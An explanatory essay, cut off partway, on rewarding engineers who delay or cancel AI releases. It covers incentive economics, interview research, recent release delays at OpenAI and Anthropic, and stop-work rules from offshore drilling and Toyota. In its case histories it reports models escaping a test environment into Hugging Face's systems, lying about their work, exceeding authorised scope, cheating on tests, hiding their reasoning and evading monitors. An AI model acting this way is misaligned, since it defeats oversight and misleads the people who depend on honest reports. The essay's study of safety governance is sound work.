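# Rewarding engineers for stopping or withholding AI releases

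## Why a declined launch earns no credit

AI labs are the companies and research groups that build large AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Once a lab has built a model, it must decide whether to release it to the public or to selected users outside the lab. A stop is a decision to delay, cancel, narrow or withdraw a release for safety reasons. It produces no product or revenue, and seldom any proof that it prevented harm. The people who argued for it therefore have little to show at their next performance review compared with colleagues who shipped something.

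A scheme that rewards stops tries to correct this through pay, promotion, recognition and protection from reprisals. Other organisations needed such schemes before AI labs did, and most of the useful ideas come from rules that let factory staff halt dangerous work, research on hazardous operations that rarely go wrong, whistleblower law and the economics of incentives. Judging a scheme requires understanding how labs decide whether to release a system, and why the ordinary rewards at a technology firm favour approval.

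### How a model reaches the public

Engineers first train a model on a huge amount of text, code and images, which can take thousands of chips weeks or months. They then train it further on human feedback and on tasks that software can grade, to shape how it behaves. Testers then measure the model's quality and check for dangerous abilities, such as whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Meanwhile, the lab's own staff have often begun using the model for coding and research. This internal deployment can start well before a release and continue without one, so withholding a release does not remove every risk.

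Release gates separate these stages. At each gate, named people must approve a model before it goes further. A lab may have one gate before internal deployment, another before a few customers get access, and a last one before public release. Typically, a product team presents the case for going ahead, safety and security teams report their results, and senior executives decide. Ordinary engineers rarely sign anything, but they determine much of what the signers see, because they choose which tests to run, for how long, and whether an odd result deserves a second look. *The Watchtower Imperative*, a 2026 paper on AI evaluation, argues that developers scope their in-house tests to confirm that a product is ready, when they should be looking for as many failures as possible. This claim is argued rather than measured, but it shows why rewards matter for people well below the executive level.

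Many labs also publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities the lab tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a well-known example, once committed the company to pause training or delay deployment when its safety measures lagged behind a model's capabilities. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) recounts that Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, explained that restraint by one lab "wouldn't actually help anyone" if its rivals pressed on. Safety frameworks govern the model, while the lab's rules for pay and promotion determine whether an engineer gains or loses by reporting a bad test result.

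### What technology firms reward

A software engineer at a large firm usually gets a performance rating once or twice a year. The rating affects the engineer's bonus and, over time, promotion, which brings a higher salary and more equity (shares or rights to shares in the company). Equity gives staff a stake in the firm's growth and so, indirectly, in its launches. Status is another reward, and in AI research it comes largely from having worked on a well-known model.

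Insiders' accounts of Google show how this can happen. *The Google Incentive Mismatch*, a post on the blog of the software company Warp, lists launching something new among the best ways to get promoted, and blames this for confusing new products and neglected old ones. A Google engineer quoted in *Working at Google* describes holding up projects for weeks to help a teammate whose launch was at risk. This was the right choice for the team, but it looked weak in a promotion file. After that, the engineer skipped any task that would not help the case for promotion. These are personal recollections of one firm by people with complaints about it, and they would be weak evidence on their own.

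For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers who work with generative AI and surveyed 303 people in product roles. One interviewee said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff", and that blocking a launch without offering a way forward was a disaster for the company. In the survey, 37% named a lack of incentives as an obstacle to using AI responsibly, while 77% said it was unclear what responsibility meant, so incentives are perhaps not the largest part of the problem. People who reported clear incentives at work had higher odds of having carried out audits, bias tests and adversarial tests (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). For low-effort steps that one person can take alone, such as protecting private data, the link was too weak to be statistically clear. Smith and colleagues class delaying a shipment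 as one of the demanding, collective actions that need the organisation's backing, although their survey did not ask about delays.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mostly with AI ethics staff at technology and consulting firms. Product teams were friendly until a recommendation threatened a launch date. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team against somebody's launch, and that people at the top had no incentive to. An intern at a company that made its money from user engagement had to find proof that the company would lose more by leaving its product alone than by slowing it down. He never saw proof that concrete. Launching required no comparable proof, so it was the default. Frequent reorganisations made things worse by breaking up the relationships on which ethics staff depended. The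 same intern had three bosses in three months. Such turnover also makes credit harder to get, because a manager has to remember a harm averted this year to reward it next year.

Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) report similar findings in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, based on interviews with 26 AI ethics professionals. The interviewees had no authority over products and found it hard to convey harms that had not yet happened. They made the most progress when they could present a concern as a matter of legal compliance or product quality, and other concerns tended not to be acted on.

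Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 empirical studies and found that more than 120 mention companies giving responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Staff often met resistance from leadership when that work would cost money or delay a launch. Because the figure counts papers that mention the problem, it doesn't show what share of firms have it. Most of the papers rest on interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments. Companies can change what they reward, though, at least for work that produces a document. At some companies, documenting model evaluations now counts towards performance targets, and staff keep doing it even though it is laborious.

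Most of this research concerns fairness, privacy and transparency in commercial products. It seems fairly safe to infer that the findings also apply to people who test the most advanced models for catastrophic misuse, since those people work in the same industry under similar systems of review, but a lab with an unusually strong safety culture could be an exception.

### Why unmeasured work loses

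*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 article, collects cases in which an organisation rewards one kind of behaviour while hoping for another. In one entry in its table, which could describe a software firm, managers hope for commitment to quality but reward "shipping on schedule, even with defects". Kerr says one cause is that some parts of a job are much more visible than others; in sport, for example, goals are easier to see than passes.

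His medical example is the most instructive for AI labs. A doctor who pronounces a sick person well faces guilt, embarrassment and possibly a lawsuit, while one who pronounces a well person sick risks little and may gain a regular patient, so doctors err towards finding illness. A lab can also err in two ways. It can make a false stop, holding back a release that would have caused no serious harm, or a missed stop, allowing a release that causes serious harm a stop would have prevented. The lab's incentives are the reverse of the doctor's. A false stop costs revenue at once and everybody knows who asked for it, whereas a missed stop may take months to come to light, and dozens of people then share responsibility for it. Whether caution is rewarded therefore depends on which mistake people can see and trace.

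Pay can also make people too cautious. In Broward County, Florida, court-appointed psychiatrists earned $325 for finding an elderly or disabled person incapacitated and $125 for finding the person competent. Of 598 cases completed in 1993, 570 ended in a finding of incapacity. Kerr does not say what a neutral fee would have produced, so this figure alone is weak evidence that the fees influenced the findings. Even so, a fee that pays engineers more for stopping a release than for approving it would be a bad design.

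*On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* (Boettger and Greer, 1994) defends such arrangements. It argues that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals, and that it can be wise to reward one and only hope for the other. A lab is in this position because it needs launches to survive and restraint to avoid disasters, so it might sensibly pay for launches and leave restraint to professional conscience. This defence works only if conscience is strong enough to outweigh the rewards for launching, which depends on how large those rewards are.

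The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out the consequences formally. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study an employer who wants several things from one worker and can measure only some of them. In a simple version, an engineer gives attention s to shipping and attention c to checking for danger. The lab can measure shipping, with some error, and cannot measure checking at all. It pays a fixed wage w plus a bonus at rate b on measured shipping. What the package is worth to the engineer is

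w + b·s − C(s + c) − ½·r·b²·σ²

where C is the personal cost of the total effort, r is the engineer's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. Suppose the engineer moves an hour from checking to shipping. Total effort is unchanged, so C is unchanged, and the bonus rises by b. The engineer gains from every such move, and therefore any bonus above zero, however small, drives checking to nothing. If a model that nobody has checked is worthless to the lab, the best bonus rate is exactly zero. This holds even for an engineer who doesn't mind risk at all.

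Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people on a flat wage still work willingly up to a point. Up to that point, they don't care how they divide their time, so they follow the employer's wishes. The result depends heavily on this assumption, which is plausible for researchers who like their jobs but less so for people doing tedious testing.

In practice shipping and checking compete for time only in part, and the model covers that case too. The sign of the best bonus is then the sign of

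(value of an extra hour of shipping) − (value of an extra hour of checking) × k

where k is the amount of checking that an extra hour of shipping crowds out. Take invented numbers: an hour of checking is worth three times an hour of shipping, and k is one half. The expression comes to 1 − 1.5, which is negative, and the lab ought to pay no launch bonus whatever. But k can itself be negative. If early checks save rework later, the two activities help each other and a launch bonus encourages both. Ethics staff who tell product teams that they have come to help make a better product, as one of the interviewees of Ali and colleagues does, are betting on this. The bet often pays when the problem is an ordinary defect. It can't pay for a stop, because a stop wipes out the measured output altogether. On this point the conflict inside a lab is sharper than the one in the model, where the neglected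 task merely takes up time.

According to Holmstrom and Milgrom, an employer can encourage a neglected task by rewarding it or by weakening the reward for whatever competes with it. If nobody can measure the neglected task, only the second option is available. They also find that the employer should give easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. For a lab, this supports having separate testers whose pay does not depend on launches. Firms do behave somewhat this way. The fast-food chains discussed in the paper let franchisees keep at least 90% of sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit incentive on sales or profit. One reading is that the companies did not want those managers to run down the business to increase this year's takings.

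Neither of these accounts explains why managers fail to notice the damage and change the rewards. Repenning and Sterman carried out more than a dozen case studies of firms trying to improve how they worked. Their paper, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001), takes its title from a remark by an engineer at a car company, and it attributes the firms' usual failure to a delay. When a team falls behind, it can skip maintenance, training or documentation and put the time into output. Output rises immediately but the team's capability declines only later, so the shortcut looks like a success while people are paying attention to it.

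Managers then overestimate how well pressure works. In an example from the paper, a team needs six more hours of productive work per person each week, and the manager applies pressure. Two of the hours come from shorter breaks and four from improvement work that the team quietly drops. The manager credits all six hours to the pressure and so overrates its effect threefold. The firm also promotes people who rescue troubled projects at the last minute, and once in senior posts they tend to favor others like themselves. One project leader admitted to having risen this way.

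If a team cuts two weeks of testing and the model goes out on time without causing harm, the lab can easily conclude that the testing was unnecessary. A factory that neglects prevention eventually sees its machines break down and its yields fall, but a lab may get no such warning, because a rare and severe harm may not occur until the eleventh careless release. A factory manager can also use the defect rate to show that prevention worked, while a single stopped release produces no comparable measure. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from accidents in aviation, nuclear power, manufacturing and finance, lists a permanent rush culture and misaligned incentives among the hazards, and recommends that organisations give their habitual critics an incentive to keep criticising.

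### One engineer's payoff

An example with illustrative figures shows how strongly an engineer's incentives can favor launching. Suppose that a launch is worth $80,000 more to an engineer than a stop, counting the bonus, the effect on promotion and the value of equity. If the release causes serious harm, there is a 20% chance that somebody traces it to the engineer, which would cost them $100,000. Let p be the probability that the release causes serious harm.

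Expected personal cost of launching = p × 0.20 × $100,000 = p × $20,000

Self-interest favors stopping the release only if p × $20,000 exceeds $80,000. This would require p to be greater than 4, which is impossible because p is a probability. Even an engineer who is certain that the release will cause serious harm is $60,000 better off letting it proceed.

Stopping a launch is in the engineer's interest when p is greater than L / (q × F), where L is the personal gain from launching, q the chance of being traced and F the personal cost of being traced. Perfect tracing would lower the threshold only to 80%. With tracing still at 20%, reaching a threshold of 1% through punishment alone would require a personal cost of $40 million, which no employer can impose on an engineer. Cutting the gain from launching to $200 would achieve the same threshold without raising that cost. These figures illustrate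 Holmström and Milgrom's advice that, where harm is hard to trace, reducing the reward for launching is far easier than increasing the penalty. If L is zero, however, the threshold is also zero, and the engineer has a personal incentive to stop a launch on the slightest suspicion. The threshold implied by the engineer's pay may not be the right one for the lab as a whole.

### Rivals and departing staff

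An executive deciding whether to release a model faces a similar calculation with larger amounts, many of which depend on rival labs. Qi models two firms whose AI systems improve with time. The firm that releases first takes the larger share of the market, α. A firm with no rival would wait until its product reached its greatest value, after allowing for the cost of delay. With a rival, going first becomes worthwhile once α times the product's current value equals (1 − α) times that peak value, which is what the firm would get by letting the other go first and then waiting. If α is 0.6, this happens when the product reaches two-thirds of its peak value, and if α is 0.75, when it reaches one-third. The best release date for society is later than even the lone firm would choose, because part of the harm from a poor release falls on other people.

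Qi's model has both firms releasing at the early date, but under the paper's own payoffs, a firm that saw its rival release first would do better to wait. The model still predicts a premature first release. A more serious weakness is that it assumes a better system is always less harmful, so enough delay would remove any danger. That assumption fits an AI system that needs more testing, but not one that is dangerous because it is so capable, where the right decision may be to cancel it.

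*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a different choice: how a firm divides its resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. With more firms in the race, each puts a larger share into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Wioletta Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would strike a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. In the same model, if one firm can credibly commit to going slower, its rivals should slow down too. Kaplan's remark contradicts this, and the disagreement depends on whether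 rivals can see the commitment and believe it.

A lab that pauses may also lose people. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a post on an online forum, argues that a pause would most affect the staff who make models more capable, and that these people tend to have high status, long service and valuable knowledge. They could take that knowledge to a competitor that had not paused. The first lab would then fall behind and the danger would move elsewhere, so a lab that foresees this has a reason never to pause. The post suggests early warning, other projects to work on and paid leave as remedies. A commenter adds that labs should pay mainly in money that keeps its value during a pause, because shares in future profits would lose much of theirs. The author disclaims any knowledge of how labs govern themselves and offers one parallel, the staff revolt at OpenAI after its board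 dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The revolt showed how much leverage employees have, but not that they would use it against a pause on safety grounds, which some staff would presumably welcome.

### What pulls the other way

Labs sometimes stop a release, because money isn't the only thing that matters to them. They also consider their reputation, customers and regulators. Deng and colleagues report that staff win support for responsible-AI work by appealing to long-term profit, the company's reputation, customer demand and especially current and future regulation, but that arguments from profit tend to produce shallow compliance.

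Legal liability works the same way. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes that governments require frontier labs to carry insurance, so that insurers would insist on minimum safeguards. It also argues that managers probably put short-term revenue ahead of long-term safety, and that many AI startups lose so much money that they are under pressure just to survive. A firm that is nearly out of money also has few assets with which to pay damages.

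Some of this reaches the engineer through equity. Suppose that a serious harm would reduce the value of the engineer's shares by $500,000, whether or not anyone traced it to a particular person. The expected cost of launching becomes p × $520,000, and the threshold in the example drops from 4, which is impossible for a probability, to about 15%. Equity therefore rewards engineers for launches in ordinary times but also exposes them to losses in a disaster.

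Conviction may matter more than any of these. By July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Signing a petition for everyone to slow down is much less of a personal risk than holding up one's own team's launch, and the signatories accepted that no lab could slow down alone. Still, people who care about the outcome behave differently from the engineer in the example. On the original figures, and with no change in pay, someone who would find playing a part in a serious harm as bad as losing $1.6 million has a threshold of about 5%. But a lab that relies on such people can find it hard to keep them. One person interviewed by Ali and colleagues had started the AI ethics work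 at his company and then left, because he expected to be the one who would have to tell a team to pull its product and saw nothing to protect him when he did.

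## What happened when AI labs held releases back

Since 2019, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have publicly delayed, narrowed, withdrawn or cancelled several releases on safety grounds. The companies describe the danger at length in their announcements, but they seldom reveal what someone designing a reward system would most like to know, such as who first objected and how the discussion went.

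### Three early cases at OpenAI

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but published only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November. By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and outsiders had already trained their own copy. Critics called the nine-month delay a publicity stunt, while defenders thought it a useful rehearsal for more dangerous models, and the absence of visible harm was consistent with both views.

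In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that it should have held back. It finished the rollout on 25 April and began withdrawing the update on 28 April because the new version flattered users, fed their anger and encouraged rash decisions. According to the account OpenAI published that May, automated tests had looked good and a small group of users had liked the update. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they had not identified flattery as the problem, and OpenAI's launch process had no test for it. OpenAI relied on the test results and the users' response, and afterwards called this the wrong decision. It promised to block future launches over such concerns even when the measurements looked good.

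The public knows about those testers because the release failed within days. If OpenAI had listened to them, it would probably have fixed the update quietly, and nobody outside the company would have heard they were right.

Three months later OpenAI was about to release an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. On 11 July its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed time for more safety tests and didn't know how long they would take. He pointed out that nobody can recall such a model once it is out. Researchers then retrained a copy for biological and cyber misuse, to see how dangerous an attacker could make it, and found that it stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high risk. The model came out on 5 August, about three weeks late. Altman had already postponed it once in June for reasons unrelated to safety, so an outsider can't easily tell how much of the second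 delay the tests required.

### Claude Mythos and the halt of Fable

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills, in April 2026, and at first gave it only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later said in a reply to a critic that the company first had models of this class in February and made them generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks (Constantin, 2026, *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*). "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote.

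The delay was shorter than the four months between February and June, since every lab needs some time to test a model and prepare it for sale. If Anthropic would otherwise have put Mythos on general sale in April, the safeguards delayed it by about two months. The restriction also failed to keep everyone out. *GPT 6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a post on a personal blog, says that a group on the chat platform Discord worked out the model's web address from Anthropic's naming habits and a contractor's access.

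The public version was Claude Fable 5, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz described as a Mythos-class model with strong safeguards (*AI #172*). It soon went offline. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #173* that, by the seventh day of the halt, the Trump administration would allow its return only if Anthropic fixed a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the safeguards. He thought this condition was impossible to meet, because a model that is good at writing secure code also knows what insecure code looks like. In his view, Anthropic could close the gap only by removing much of Fable's ability to program. This is the only case here in which a government had the final say.

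### Astra, slowed and then released

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. On the night of 6 August, it concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model that had played no part in the breach. "Critical" is a level in OpenAI's safety framework that covers, among other things, a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

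OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, credits the finding to internal evaluations and expert assessments without naming anyone. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*), so the delay seems to have been OpenAI's own choice.

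Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, was still on hold. New monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the monitored activity.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. It had never published a release date, so outsiders can't tell how late the model was. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's statement just before the launch, reports some results of the wait. Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, against 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that tempted a model to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task, Sol did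 so 56% of the time and Astra never did.

OpenAI traces part of the improvement in these figures to long-running work that began with the data used in the first stage of training, so the delay can't explain all of it. OpenAI also acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that, even after the delay, Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and could sometimes escape detection when testers told it to try. The company released the model anyway, in a week when Anthropic, Meta and Google also announced updates to their leading models, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

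### GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelled

Less than four weeks after that launch, OpenAI cancelled the next version. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's report that OpenAI's own researchers raised concerns during internal testing and the company gave up a launch planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope of what users had authorised and one of whether it truthfully reported what it had done.

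News that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra came a day before the company's annual developer conference, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026). The timing was awkward, but OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell. It also meant to keep the cancelled model for further research, according to *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception* (Davis, 2026), so it did not lose everything it had spent on training.

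Unlike the GPT-4o testers, the researchers could show a measured decline compared with a model already on the market, and did not have to prove that the new model would cause harm.

### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calling for laws to slow the development of the most advanced AI. He also disclosed several delays at his company, Anthropic, which some news coverage conflated. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its makers intend). The headline of Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, suggests instead that Anthropic had put off a release by six weeks.

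Two other decisions came closer to release. In a passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because the software that detects and blocks misuse was not yet good enough for them. It had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it continued testing. He gave no end date for the pause and did not say in that passage which models it affected.

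No incident prompted the pretraining delay, according to the essay paragraph reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, ABC News reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that rate, six weeks in late 2026 would bring about as much progress on such tasks as twelve weeks did in 2025. Anthropic may extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress in January.

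### Who started the stops

| Case | Who or what raised the concern | Who decided | How long it lasted | Main recorded cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Fear of fake news and spam | OpenAI | Nine months, in stages | Little on record |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Testers before release, users after it | OpenAI, which released and then withdrew it | Withdrawal began after three days | A public reversal |
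| Open-weight model, July 2025 | Need for more safety tests | OpenAI; Altman announced it | About three weeks | A late launch |
| Mythos, 2026 | The model's hacking skills | Anthropic | Up to four months | Part of a lead over rivals |
| Fable, June 2026 | A jailbreak | US government | At least a week | Lost use and sales, amount unknown |
| Astra, August 2026 | Internal tests and expert assessments | OpenAI | 27 days from announcement to release | Paused training, extra monitoring |
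| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Researchers testing the model | OpenAI; Jain explained it | Cancelled | The October launch |
| Anthropic's releases, autumn 2026 | Weak misuse detection | Anthropic; Amodei announced it | No end date given | Later launches |

Staff clearly warned of problems in two of these cases. The GPT-4o testers failed to prevent a release, while the GPT-6.1 researchers succeeded. With Astra, employees ran the tests, but OpenAI's safety framework already required stronger safeguards after such a result, so nobody had to persuade the company from scratch. Executives announced the other stops, except the government's. An executive who announces a stop may be acting on a junior engineer's warning, but outsiders can't tell from the announcement.

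Staff can also influence these decisions without objecting to a particular launch. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company had not paused work in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, which reports his view, lists four senior people in safety and ethics roles who had recently left. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some in the industry thought an open letter from employees had led directly to the summer's training pauses. But OpenAI and Anthropic had both just had alarming incidents, and might well have paused without the letter.

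No tester or engineer is named in these accounts as having started a stop. Jain comes closest, but she was explaining a company decision as head of a department. In his reply to his critic, Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer, but he presented them as the company's record. Some anonymity may be deliberate, since an engineer known for blocking their colleagues' launch could suffer for it. The lab could also have rewarded the GPT-6.1 researchers privately, through pay or promotion, and the public record wouldn't show it.

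### Staff who think more models should stay inside

Some employees want their companies to go much further. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two labs. They told her that many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether, and some supported keeping the strongest models for internal use.

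The fears have a technical basis. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models get better at passing them by cheating. Researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch this, but Mills' sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide or falsify their reasoning. Several employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

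An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson added that Anthropic might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed pretraining a model. Anthropic's reply came six days before Amodei's essay.

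Two dozen people are enough to show that the debate is real and serious. They can't show how common the view is, because worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter, and Mills gives no count of those who disagree. It is also unclear whether such objections contributed to the pause in releases that Amodei disclosed the following week. If they did, the pause would be the most important stop yet prompted by rank-and-file staff.

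### Were the announcements publicity?

People have been suspicious of these announcements since GPT-2, because a company that withholds a model for being too powerful is also advertising its power. techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* calls Anthropic's reputation for responsibility a market position. Nolan observed in September that the two labs seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety while both prepared to go public. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, eleven days after they began trading. One day's movement in a newly listed share is poor evidence of what investors thought about a six-week delay, but it doesn't suggest that they were alarmed.

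How much a lab loses by stopping a release helps to distinguish a sincere stop from a sham. Let B be the value of the good publicity to the lab, C what the lab loses from the delay, and H the value it places on avoiding the harm it expects.

A lab that sees no danger stops if B > C

A lab that sees a danger stops if B + H > C

An outsider learns what the lab believes only when the delay costs more than the publicity is worth. Suppose a delay costs $300 million and the publicity is worth $100 million. A lab that still delays must value the harm avoided at more than $200 million. If the publicity is worth $400 million, the delay pays for itself and an outsider learns nothing about the lab's beliefs. Real figures are hard to find because labs report what they gave up mainly in weeks, computing power and reassigned staff.

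The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra looks good in this comparison. OpenAI lost a launch and got poor publicity, since it had to admit that its new model was more deceptive than the old one. Anthropic's conduct in the summer is also hard to explain as an attempt to win praise. After its models took unauthorised actions during tests, it paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It had already begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, according to Nolan, and its product teams paused work on new features. It disclosed the training pauses only on 1 September, as Axios reports in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In mid-August, when some of these pauses were probably still in force, the company was publicly arguing that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary.

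The six-week pretraining delay is so far the least convincing sacrifice. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would use the time and computing power for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would expose a fake pause. Anthropic has also given outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, and they might notice one. Both checks depend on people being willing and free to speak. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than each company deciding for itself.

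Amodei openly wants restraint to be seen. In his essay he recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies then almost always became more interested in the same practice. If he is right, one lab's caution spreads to its rivals through publicity, and a stop that nobody heard about would do less good. This partly answers his colleague Jared Kaplan's objection that restraint by one lab helps nobody. But the same reasoning would make a well-publicized delay attractive to a lab that saw no danger, provided the delay did it little harm. Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's standards are far too low, allows in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it. He writes that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes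 outside pressure leaves it little choice. Judging by these cases, that seems about right, and it applies to OpenAI as well.

### Stops that nobody announced

All these cases are public because a company chose to disclose them, a reporter found out, or a government stepped in. Little is known about others. Fortune (2026) mentions in passing that an unnamed OpenAI model played a key part in the Hugging Face breach and that OpenAI has since deactivated it. It is unknown whether OpenAI had ever planned to release the model, who wanted it deactivated, or whether anyone objected. Equally little is known about the model whose internal use Anthropic restricted.

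The smallest stops probably leave no public record. A tester who persuades a team to spend two more weeks on a model before anyone has set a launch date will not appear in a company blog post. Neither will a tester who raised the same concern and was overruled, unless the release later goes wrong in public, as the GPT-4o update did. People outside the labs therefore cannot know what share of planned releases are stopped, or how often staff objections succeed. The published cases also tend to be large decisions that executives were willing to defend in public, whereas the people who most need a system of credit are those whose objections never led to such a decision.

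## Writing a rule that lets staff stop a release

In most of the cases above, executives made the decision and staff could only try to persuade them. Some other industries give ordinary workers stop authority, the right to pause work without a manager's consent. Their rules have to specify what counts as a good enough reason to stop, who may restart the work, and what happens to a worker who turns out to be wrong. A lab writing its own rule can borrow many of these provisions.

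### Offshore drilling

BSEE, the US offshore safety regulator, added stop authority to its rules for oil and gas operators in 2013. The rules, listed in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*, require every operator to give all personnel, including contractors, the right and the responsibility to stop work or decline a task when they see an imminent danger. A danger qualifies if it "could reasonably be expected to cause" death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm, so the worker doesn't have to prove that an accident is coming.

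Anyone who receives a notice to stop must comply immediately, and the person in charge of the job must see that the work stops in an orderly and safe way. Work can resume only when the person with "ultimate work authority" determines that there is no danger or that it has passed. This named individual has the final say over activities on the facility, and everyone on board must know who it is at all times, including when the role changes hands. The operator must put the decision to restart in writing, teach the procedure to newcomers and review it at every safety meeting.

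The rule also requires that workers be able to use this authority without fear of reprisal, but the stop-work provision itself contains no remedy for a worker who suffers reprisal.

Parts of this rule would suit an AI lab badly. The person in charge of getting the work done can restart it without anyone else's agreement. On a rig that person shares the danger, which an executive launching a model mostly does not. The rule requires a record of the restart but not of the stop, so an operator that kept only the required records would struggle to learn how often workers had been right to stop a job. The word "imminent" is also a problem, because a model may do no harm until months after its release.

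### Toyota's andon cord

The andon cord is a rope above the assembly line in Toyota's factories, named after the signboard that lights up when a worker pulls it. Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can't Stop the Whole Factory* (2026), drawing on a handbook by Jeff Liker and David Meier, explains that a pull can stop one segment of the line, not the whole factory as people often say. The pull sounds an alarm and turns on a yellow light, but the line keeps moving until it reaches the next "fixed position", the end of one complete work cycle. That gives a team leader perhaps 5 to 30 seconds to arrive. If the leader and the worker fix the fault in time, the leader pulls the cord again and the line never stops. Otherwise, that segment stops, but small stocks of part-finished cars between segments keep the others going for a few minutes.

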